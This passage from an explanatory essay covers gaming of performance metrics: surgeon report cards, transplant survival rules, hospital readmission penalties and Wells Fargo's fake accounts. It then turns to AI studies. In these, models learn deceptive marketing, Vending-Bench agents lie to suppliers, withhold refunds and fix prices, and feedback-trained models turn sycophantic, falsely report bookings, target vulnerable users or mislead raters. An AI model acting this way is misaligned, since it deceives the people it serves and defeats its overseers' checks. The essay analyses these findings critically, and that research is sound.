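Compared with the other states, the chance that a heart attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital during the previous year. Among sicker patients, bypasses did not increase, and angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon, became less common. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%. The researchers found that the death rate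 among these sicker patients rose by 0.8 points when they assumed that New York's reports took effect in 1993, but they found no clear rise when they assumed 1991.

Dranove and colleagues then repeated the calculation using only bypass patients, as the earlier studies had done. This time the reports appeared to lower the one-year death rate by about one percentage point. The same Medicare records seem to show success among people who got the operation and harm among sicker people who might have needed it.

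Better surgery may still explain some of the fall in deaths, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of choosing healthier patients. The reports also seem to have led to more of the sickest patients being treated at teaching hospitals, where they may have had more to gain. The data cover at most the first four years, which is too short a time for many weak surgeons to improve or leave. But the rise in heart failure among sicker patients persisted when the researchers used only three neighbouring states for comparison, so regional differences are a less likely explanation for the harm.

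California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness rather than by operation. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of selection there, and heart failure after a heart attack became slightly less common. They had expected these reports to have little effect, because similar federal figures already existed, so the findings are only suggestive. Still, reporting by illness removes much of the reward for refusing an operation. A surgeon judged on all 200 people in the example would look worse after turning away the 25 sickest, because deaths would rise from nine to 14.

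### The one-year mark

In 2007 CMS set standards for organ transplant programmes that relied heavily on the share of patients alive one year after surgery. If a programme's survival rate fell too far below the expected rate, CMS could investigate and eventually stop paying for its transplants. More than 20 programmes lost Medicare funding in the decade to 2019, and most closed.

In October 2019 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published recordings of staff meetings at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey. In them, staff discussed Darryl Young, a 61-year-old former truck driver who had received a new heart on 21 September 2018 and had never woken up. The transplant team believed he never would. When a cardiologist asked about him the following April, Mark Zucker, the director of the heart and lung transplant programmes, replied, "Need to keep him alive till June 30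 at a minimum." That was the date of the next report on survival rates. Zucker also warned staff not to offer Young's family palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of survival, until September, a full year after the transplant.

The hospital had transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six of the patients had already died. That meant a one-year survival rate of 84.2%, compared with a recent national figure of 91.5%, and Young's death would have lowered it to 81.6%. With so few patients, luck has a large effect. If every patient had had the national average chance of survival, the chance of six or more deaths would still have been about 10%, and the chance of seven or more about 4%.

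Zucker called the plan unethical and immoral but practical, because a programme that regulators shut down cannot save anybody. Patients might have died if the programme had closed and other hospitals could not take them, but that did not entitle the team to hide a decision from the person with the right to make it. Young had chosen his sister Andrea to decide about his care if he could not, and nobody at the hospital asked her what she wanted until ten months after the operation.

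Yosry Awad, another heart recipient, spent extra days in hospital although three people familiar with his case said he no longer had a medical reason to be there. His record included a note that he would stay "to hit his one year anniversary". A surgeon recalled a lung patient who stayed until day 366, left for a rehabilitation centre and died that day. That patient counts as a success in the one-year survival rate. The hospital told ProPublica that selected recordings could distort the intent of complex medical discussions, and that its programme had consistently met the requirements for funding.

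Federal inspectors investigated after the story appeared. According to a ProPublica follow-up, they concluded in December 2019 that the hospital had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious finding they can make. They listed ten adverse events between January 2018 and April 2019. After one heart patient suffered brain damage in March 2018, the hospital's review recommended checking the blood pressure monitoring equipment, but inspectors found no evidence that anyone had done so. Another patient suffered brain damage less than a month later, as did Young in September. Doctors had written in his records that his outlook was poor, but the inspectors found no evidence that they had told his family.

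The hospital disputed some of the findings and said it had kept the family informed. CMS lifted the "immediate jeopardy" label after the hospital changed its policies. The poor survival rate had probably been a useful warning, since it coincided with safety problems that the hospital had identified but not fixed. Keeping Young alive until his anniversary weakened the warning without fixing the problems. He died in September 2022 without ever waking. ProPublica later reported that the hospital had carried out its corrective plans, but that one-year survival for its heart transplants between January 2021 and June 2023 was still below the national average.

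### New measures for transplant programmes

CMS had decided to drop its survival requirement before the Newark story appeared. A rule in the Federal Register (2019), published on 30 September, removed it for established programmes renewing their Medicare approval, though new programmes still had to meet it. CMS's *Omnibus Burden Reduction (Conditions of Participation) Final Rule* (2019) explains that the requirement may have led programmes to avoid certain patients, and that many organs had gone unused. Some commenters on the proposal feared that CMS would no longer notice failing programmes. CMS replied that it would continue its inspections and that survival figures would remain public.

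The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant system, used to base its own monitoring on two one-year survival rates, one for patients and one for transplanted organs. According to UNOS (2025), a non-profit that has long run the system's operations, OPTN's board voted in December 2021 to replace them with four measures, two of which concern what happens before a transplant. *For Transplant Center Professionals*, a guide from SRTR, the registry that calculates the figures, gives the limits that trigger a review of an adult programme.

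| Measure | Limit, relative to the expected rate |
|---|---|
| Organ failure or death in the first 90 days | Above 2.25 |
| Organ failure or death between 90 days and one year | Above 2.25 |
| Acceptance of organs offered to the programme's patients | Below 0.30 |
| Deaths among patients on the waiting list | Above 1.75 |

A review begins if the programme has more than a 50% probability of being beyond any of these limits, which gives small programmes some protection against bad luck. The acceptance formula also adds two to both the actual and the expected number of acceptances, so a programme that was expected to accept one organ but accepted none scores 2/3 instead of zero.

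The measure of waiting-list deaths makes it harder for a programme to improve its figures by dropping patients. If a programme removes someone from its list for being too ill, the registry keeps following that person and counts a later death against the programme. But the registry cannot count people the programme never listed, so a hospital can still refuse risky patients at the start.

The limits for the two survival measures were 1.75 until March 2025. OPTN proposed loosening them to remove barriers to more transplants, with a target of 60,000 from deceased donors in 2026. With a looser limit, one more death is less likely to push a programme over it. But the second measure still ends at one year, so a programme close to the limit still has a reason to keep a patient alive until then.

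Each added measure can create new pressures, so having more of them is not always better. OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (2021) records its heart committee's worry that the acceptance measure might harm programmes. In Europe, *Performance indicators for organ donation and transplantation programmes in Europe* (2026) proposed 84 indicators, 25 of them as a very high priority, and advised using them together with qualitative assessment. This makes it harder for a programme to look better overall by manipulating one number, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give each indicator and the qualitative assessment.

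### Readmissions that did not count

Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program penalises hospitals when too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. Congress created it in 2010, and penalties began in October 2012 for readmissions of patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* explains that CMS compares each hospital's risk-adjusted readmissions over three years with the national average, and can cut its payments to the hospital by up to 3%. About half of all hospitals will always face a penalty, even if they all improve. Penalties reached nearly $2 billion by 2018, according to AJMC, a managed care journal.

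Hospitals can influence readmissions more easily than deaths because they decide whether to admit a patient. A hospital can instead keep a patient "under observation", often on the same ward with the same staff, and bill the stay as outpatient care. An observation stay soon after a discharge does not count as a readmission. A patient's return after an observation stay doesn't count either, because the hospital never formally admitted the patient the first time.

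Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, measured the effect of these omissions in a sample of 8.9 million hospital stays. By the official definition, readmissions for the three conditions fell from 22.14% before the programme to 20.65% after penalties began, a drop of about 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers included observation stays, both as first visits and as returns, the drop was only 0.66 points. Counted the same way, readmissions for conditions outside the programme fell by 0.76 points, so there was no sign that the penalties had made a difference.

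This does not prove that hospitals were gaming the programme, because they had other reasons to use observation in the same years. Medicare's auditors were refusing to pay for some short admissions, and a new rule discouraged admitting patients who would stay for less than two midnights. An earlier study by Zuckerman and colleagues found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions had not made greater use of observation after discharge. But it left out patients whose first stay was under observation, and including them matters a good deal. When Sabbatini and colleagues counted observation stays as returns but not as first stays, readmissions for the penalised conditions still fell by 0.31 points more than readmissions for other conditions.

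Changes in record-keeping also made readmissions appear to fall. In 2011 Medicare's electronic claims forms began to accept up to 25 diagnoses instead of ten. Hospitals could now list more of each patient's illnesses without exaggerating, which raised the expected number of readmissions and lowered the adjusted rate, as in the last row of the surgeon's table. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* reports that allowing for the change removes 48% of the decline in risk-adjusted readmissions. Sabbatini and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the first nine diagnoses throughout, so the effect of observation stays is additional.

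There is some evidence that hospitals responded to the money. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* followed hospitals from 2016 to 2019, well after the change to the forms, and found that those with more money at stake improved more. About a third of this association was regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. However, the study relied on the official measure, which still leaves out observation stays and emergency department visits, as Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*.

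Hospitals with many poor patients are more likely to be penalised, even after risk adjustment. This is difficult to correct by adding poverty and homelessness to the calculation. *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025) shows that hospitals recorded social problems less often for patients with a higher risk of death, so patients with such a problem on their record were less likely to die within 30 days than patients without one. A formula built on these records could count homelessness as lowering a patient's risk of death.

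### Whether deaths rose

A hospital trying to avoid readmissions might turn away somebody who needs a bed. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, looked for such harm in 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among patients with heart failure and among those with pneumonia. NEJM Journal Watch puts the increase after the programme's announcement at 0.22 percentage points, or roughly two extra deaths per thousand patients. In a passage quoted by The Hospitalist, Wadhera and colleagues wrote that it was possible but not established that the programme had caused the extra deaths.

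Khera and colleagues studied a similar population and found no evidence of harm. Deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement, and the rise had begun as early as 2007. The monthly increase grew to 0.010 points after the announcement, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Deaths after discharge for pneumonia had also been rising but stopped rising after the announcement, and deaths after discharge for heart attacks showed no clear trend in any period.

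The two studies' results on heart failure are closer than their conclusions. An extra 0.006 points a month would add up to 0.18 points over the 30 months between the announcement and the first penalties, which is not far from Wadhera's figure. Khera's data are too imprecise to rule out an increase of that size. They give much less support to the idea that the programme caused pneumonia deaths.

Another explanation is that hospitals were admitting fewer people with mild illness. Khera and colleagues found that admissions fell for all three conditions, while the heart failure and pneumonia patients who were admitted had more risk factors. If risk adjustment missed part of that change, death rates would rise even if care stayed the same. The claim that the programme killed people is therefore unproven, as is much of the improvement that was supposed to justify it.

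The readmissions penalty has a flaw that would matter if hospitals turned patients away. A patient who dies at home within 30 days of discharge, without returning to hospital, does not count as a readmission. CMS separately publishes deaths within 30 days of admission, but the penalty does not depend on them.

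## Sales and election votes

For more than a decade, branch staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, recorded sales that customers had not agreed to. This happened even though a sale should be harder to fake than a readmission rate, because a customer has to agree to it.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

From 1998 Wells Fargo put more and more weight on selling extra products to existing customers. Branch staff had sales targets for accounts and cards, which generally rose every year. According to the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020), the bank eventually admitted that between 2002 and 2016 staff forged customers' signatures, opened credit cards in their names and created PINs to activate debit cards nobody had requested. Staff also moved customers' money into the new accounts, a practice known inside the bank as "simulated funding".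 They changed customers' contact details so that customers would not hear about the accounts and the bank could not reach them for satisfaction surveys.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, fined Wells Fargo $100 million in 2016. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* gives the bank's estimate that customers may not have authorised about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications. Some customers paid overdraft fees because staff had moved money from their existing accounts into the new ones. The customer normally decides whether to buy, but Wells Fargo rewarded staff based on its own records, which staff could change without asking the customer.

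Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), from an inquiry by the bank's independent directors, gives the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial first deposit, a rough measure of how many customers wanted the accounts. That share was about 90% in 2005, fell below 80% in 2012 as sales goals became harder to reach, and was above 95% by 2016. The bank slowed the growth of its goals from 2013 and policed sales more closely at about the same time, so it is hard to say which change contributed more to the rise. The earlier figures may also overstate customer demand, since staff funded some of the accounts themselves.

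Bonuses were only part of the incentive. Staff who broke the rules mostly blamed pressure from managers, some of whom called several times a day to ask about sales. Many of these employees feared losing their jobs if they missed a target. The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal* quotes one employee's letter to the chief executive's office: "I had less stress in the 1991 Gulf War than working for Wells Fargo."

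The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules, but senior managers blamed each case on a bad employee and kept the goals. They worried that stricter checks would also reduce sales of products that customers did use. This worry was reasonable, but it led them to accept unwanted accounts as a normal side effect of selling, and they gave too little thought to the possibility that customers might never have agreed to the accounts they didn't use.

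### Training on what buyers and voters choose

Bank staff could bypass the customer, but a language model that writes advertisements has to persuade customers to choose the product. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to do this also makes it more deceptive. The Language Log post *Moloch's bargain* traces the paper's title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that nobody wants but that puts anyone who leaves at a disadvantage.

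The experiment used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was also the larger of the two models in the Old Bailey experiment. For sales, the model received the description of an electronic product on Amazon and wrote two one-paragraph pitches. For elections, it wrote short campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress. In a third test, it turned news articles into social media posts. The instructions always required it to stay faithful to the source.

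GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, simulated an audience of 20 people, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, each with a short biography. Each member read both messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou then tried two ways of training on these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred and the reasoning that produced it, and the researchers discarded the losing message. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict what each audience member had thought. Neither method rewarded accuracy.

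The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, in direct competition with the untrained versions, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the messages for several kinds of bad content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Test and model | Choices won against the untrained model | What the checker looked for | Before training | After training |
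|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Most of the changes are in the wrong direction, but they are small. One pitch from a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. One post about a bombing in Quetta reported 80 deaths, while the article reported at least 78.

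### Problems with the headline figures

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9% and misrepresentation by 14.0%.

Sales rose by 6.3 percentage points, from 50% of choices to 56.3%, whereas the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is relative to a low starting rate and amounts to only 0.32 percentage points.

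The headline election result pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language, but these figures come from different models. The gain is Llama's after text feedback, while both increases are Qwen's after rejection fine-tuning, which gained Qwen only 2.4 points. Comparing figures from the same model does not always make the result look milder, since Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%.

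Only the social media headline, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, uses figures from a single model and method. But it omits Llama, whose disinformation fell by 28.9% under the same training while its posts became more popular. The abstract El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, has the same headline figures.

The 14.0% increase is also fragile, because it comes entirely from the first of GPT-4o's three checks of the sales pitches. In that check, GPT-4o flagged 18 of the untrained model's 1,024 pitches and 28 of the trained model's. In each of the other two, it flagged 26 pitches from each model.

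El and Zou give better evidence in the paper's appendix, where they repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time the checker flagged 22, 24 and 29 of Llama's pitches before text feedback and 33, 36 and 41 afterwards. Populist language also rose for both models with both audiences, but the average change in election disinformation with the second audience was zero.

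The labels are broader than they sound. "Disinformation" covered any number that was not in the source, even if it was true. The populism label covered phrases such as "fight for the people", which are not false. El and Zou count such language as harmful because it can oversimplify issues and turn people against each other. Human reviewers agreed with the checker on 18 of 20 examples for each of these labels, which suggests that it applied the definitions fairly well, but a reader may still reject the definitions.

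### Whether deception won the sales

The results don't show that the models won by deceiving, although the abstract suggests this when it describes their success as "achieved at the cost of alignment". Even if every additional misleading pitch from Llama had turned an even contest into a certain win, an extra 0.32% of pitches would have added only 0.16 points to its share of choices, and the actual gain was 5.9 points. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts explains at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points it gained. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose although it won hardly any more choices than before.

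Most of the improvement must have come from things the checker did not flag, possibly livelier writing or vague exaggeration, such as the phrase "high-quality materials" in another version of the watch case pitch.

El and Zou also ran a test with real people, showing 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asking which pitch would make them more likely to buy. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. At Llama's rate of misrepresentation, only one or two of those 49 pitches would have been misleading, so people were mostly responding to something other than misrepresentation. They also never bought or received the products, so they could not find out, for example, that a case described as silicone was made of something else.

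If deception contributed so little, a developer could penalise it without losing much of the gain. But longer training on sales might well produce more deception. These models trained only once, on a fixed set of winning paragraphs, whereas the simulated Old Bailey prosecutors practised repeatedly on a juror who told them what was missing.

The argument about competition holds even if the effects of training are small. When El and Zou had two differently trained versions of Llama compete for sales, each was chosen about half the time. Two rival shops that both trained their models would therefore sell about as much as before, while their customers would read slightly more misleading pitches. If only one shop stopped training, it would lose sales, so both would have a reason to continue.

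An outside company can interrupt this pattern by refusing to train the model. When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the equivalent jobs for sales and social media.

### Agents told to make a profit

Running a business offers more ways to cheat than writing a paragraph does. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test created by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. In the test, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The main score is an average over five runs. According to TechFeed, each model starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance.

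The model is not trained during the test, only instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. The results therefore show how an already trained model pursues profit, not what it would learn if profit were rewarded. The wording of the instructions may also encourage some of the behaviour.

The most detailed reports from 2026 concern Anthropic's Claude models. Claude World, quoting Andon Labs' February report, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 withheld refunds from customers and listed this at the end of the year as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also won a 40% discount from a supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought exclusively from them. In fact it had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

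Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that it still fixed prices with competitors, though less often than earlier models, and no longer lied about refunds or used supplies to control a competitor's prices. It also earned less, but the report contains an explanation other than honesty. At its highest effort setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as its predecessor and so had to condense its memory more than twice as often. It also did worse on an unrelated test.

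The improvement did not last. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described Claude Fable 5 inventing a cheaper quote from a rival distributor to get a better price from a supplier. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

Claude Opus 5 then set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says the model did so while inventing supplier bids, ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, and breaking agreements with rival agents. That account seems to merge two tests. The model set the record in runs where it had no competitors, and broke the agreements in a separate contest against other models.

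In a simulated vending contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 finished far behind in third. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. The ranking does not follow the number of broken agreements, and three balances from one contest are weak evidence of whether breaking agreements is profitable.

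Breaking an agreement isn't always bad for customers either. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, which broke faith with its rivals but gave customers a cheaper snack.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

The largest test of persuasion on real people concerned political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then discussed an issue with a model instructed to change their mind, usually for about nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The persuasive effect was the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

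The strongest standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by nearly 12 points. A month after the first experiment, a follow-up found that between 36% and 42% of an earlier version's effect remained. The study measured opinions, not votes, but a shift that lasts for weeks could matter in an election.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations from the first experiment, a method close to rejection fine-tuning, had no clear effect. The other method used a reward model that predicted how far each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the average effect of two open models, which had been 7.3 points.

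Instructions mattered about as much. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to each person added less than half a point.

The researchers also used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims that the models had made. The methods that increased persuasion systematically reduced accuracy. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

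This can happen even if false claims are no more convincing than true ones. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the most persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims, and this accounted for roughly half of the explainable differences in persuasion between models. A model that makes many claims in nine minutes may run out of facts it can state reliably and start adding doubtful claims. If listeners respond to the quantity of information and can't check it as they go, the doubtful claims will persuade them as much as the sound ones.

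The distinction affects how hard the problem is to fix. If models persuade through the quantity of claims they make, a fact-checker that removed false claims would make them somewhat less persuasive, but they could replace those claims with true ones. If falsehoods are persuasive in themselves, making models accurate will reduce their persuasiveness more. A trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy across whole methods is compatible with either explanation.

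The models in this study date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be more persuasive. Across models of different sizes, using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a persuasive effect about 1.6 points larger.

### When honesty pays

Defenders of markets would answer that sellers who care about future profits should tell the truth, because customers who feel cheated return the product, shop elsewhere and sometimes sue. El and Zou themselves suggest that real users might punish invented claims that their simulated audience let pass.

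Whether this works depends largely on how often customers find out. Suppose that a false claim wins a sale worth $10 in profit. A customer who discovers the truth gets a refund, which cancels the $10, and never returns, which costs the seller another $20 in future profit. If the chance of discovery is p, the false claim gains $10 and costs 30p on average:

average gain from lying = 10 − 30p

Lying therefore pays if fewer than one in three customers find out. A legal penalty of $15 for each discovered lie would reduce that threshold to 22%. On these figures, a false claim about silicone would lose money on average, because most buyers will handle the case within days. But few buyers can tell whether a vitamin tablet has done them any good, so a seller could lie about vitamins for years.

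Wells Fargo's hope of selling more to its existing customers did not protect them, though this standard suggested it would. Staff hid the accounts, and the cost to each customer was often too small to notice. The CFPB expected refunds to total at least $2.5 million, or about $1.20 for each suspect account if spread evenly.

Senior managers had known about the practices since 2002, according to the Justice Department, but the $3 billion settlement did not come until 2020. A branch employee with a target to meet this month has little reason to care about a fine that the bank may pay 18 years later. Honesty may therefore have been best for the bank but bad for the employee opening the accounts.

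Voters have even less protection. They can't take back a vote, and because one vote rarely decides an election, they have little reason to spend time checking what a chatbot told them. A politician who misleads them may lose the next election, but only if enough people discover the falsehood and still care about it years later.

Repeated dealing also protects only the people who take part in it. Opus 4.6 could mislead a supplier with little risk if it planned to order from them only once more. Rival sellers who meet every week have a strong reason to keep their word to each other, since a cheat can expect retaliation, but the same threat also holds cartels together at customers' expense.

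Refunds, complaints and lost business restrain a model in training only if they affect its reward. A simulated buyer who chooses a pitch and then disappears produces none of them. A developer could delay the reward until the return period ends and subtract the cost of refunds. This would discourage false claims about silicone, but it would slow training and would not discourage falsehoods that customers never discover.

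Wells Fargo announced the end of its product sales goals in September 2016 and based its new incentives on customer service, which makes it important for the bank to hear from its customers. The former chief executive had taken comfort from good customer surveys during years when some staff were keeping the surveys from people they had cheated.

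## Approval from users and raters of AI answers

AI developers also collect ratings of their models' answers, and they can train a model directly on those ratings. Paid raters compare answers, usually to other people's questions, and follow instructions about what makes an answer good. Users ask their own questions and click a thumbs up or down if they choose. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, compare two models' answers as raters do, but they ask their own questions as users do and have no training.

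Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free for developers to collect and show whether customers are pleased. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) explains why they are also easier to exploit than raters' choices. A model normally has no information about the rater who will compare its answers, so training can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Users reveal much about themselves in their messages, so a model can learn to treat different people differently. Users also have a stake in the answer. Someone who badly wants to quit a job may reward encouragement, much as patients with colds rewarded doctors who prescribed antibiotics, while a rater reading the same conversation gains nothing from the encouragement.

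### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI published two explanations of a GPT‑4o update that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward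 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A modest change in weights can make a flattering answer beat a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.69. If it has 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The two tie at 60%, so the flattering answer wins once thumbs ratings have more than 40% of the weight. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the real ones.

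Most of the tests before release looked good. OpenAI's automated tests showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which of two answers they prefer. The update had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up, so it was likely to do well in the trial whether its answers had become better or just more flattering. OpenAI needed people other than the users to judge whether users were rewarding the wrong thing.

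Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that could hold up a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reaction instead of the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release in future, even when the test results are good.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from that reward rather than the other changes.

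### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues had run a more controlled experiment the year before, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, they trained it towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

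In one setting, simulated users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for New York.

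In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. This first result is not very surprising, because the researchers had designed every user to reward bad advice.

They then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the 2% and continued to behave well with everyone else. It could tell the groups apart from short descriptions of each user, which contained hints that the susceptible ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so some detail that correlated with the reward was enough.

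Training on ratings favours a model that gives harmful replies only to susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply raises their ratings by half a point but lowers everyone else's by half a point. Compared with always behaving well, giving the harmful reply to everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48, while giving it only to susceptible users would raise the average by 0.01. A developer who watched only the average would hardly notice the difference.

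Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not find the problem either. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as the original.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to add ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could have made a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it replaced one kind of deception with another. The model stopped falsely reporting successful bookings and more often steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to flag as harmful.

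No real users took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training. It is unknown how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, but the experiment suggests that even a small number could matter.

### A dispute about paid raters

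Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that ordinary RLHF also made models better at passing off mistakes as correct, even without gullible users or any intention to deceive. They trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

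The researchers then paid people to judge the results. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
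|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so nearly all the extra approval went to answers that were no more correct. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models answered correctly more often and misled people much less often.

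Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading experiment had given the model little chance to be right (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). Carroll had also worked on the simulated users. The critics agree that training on users' feedback can teach models to mislead, but they have doubts about paid raters and this particular evidence.

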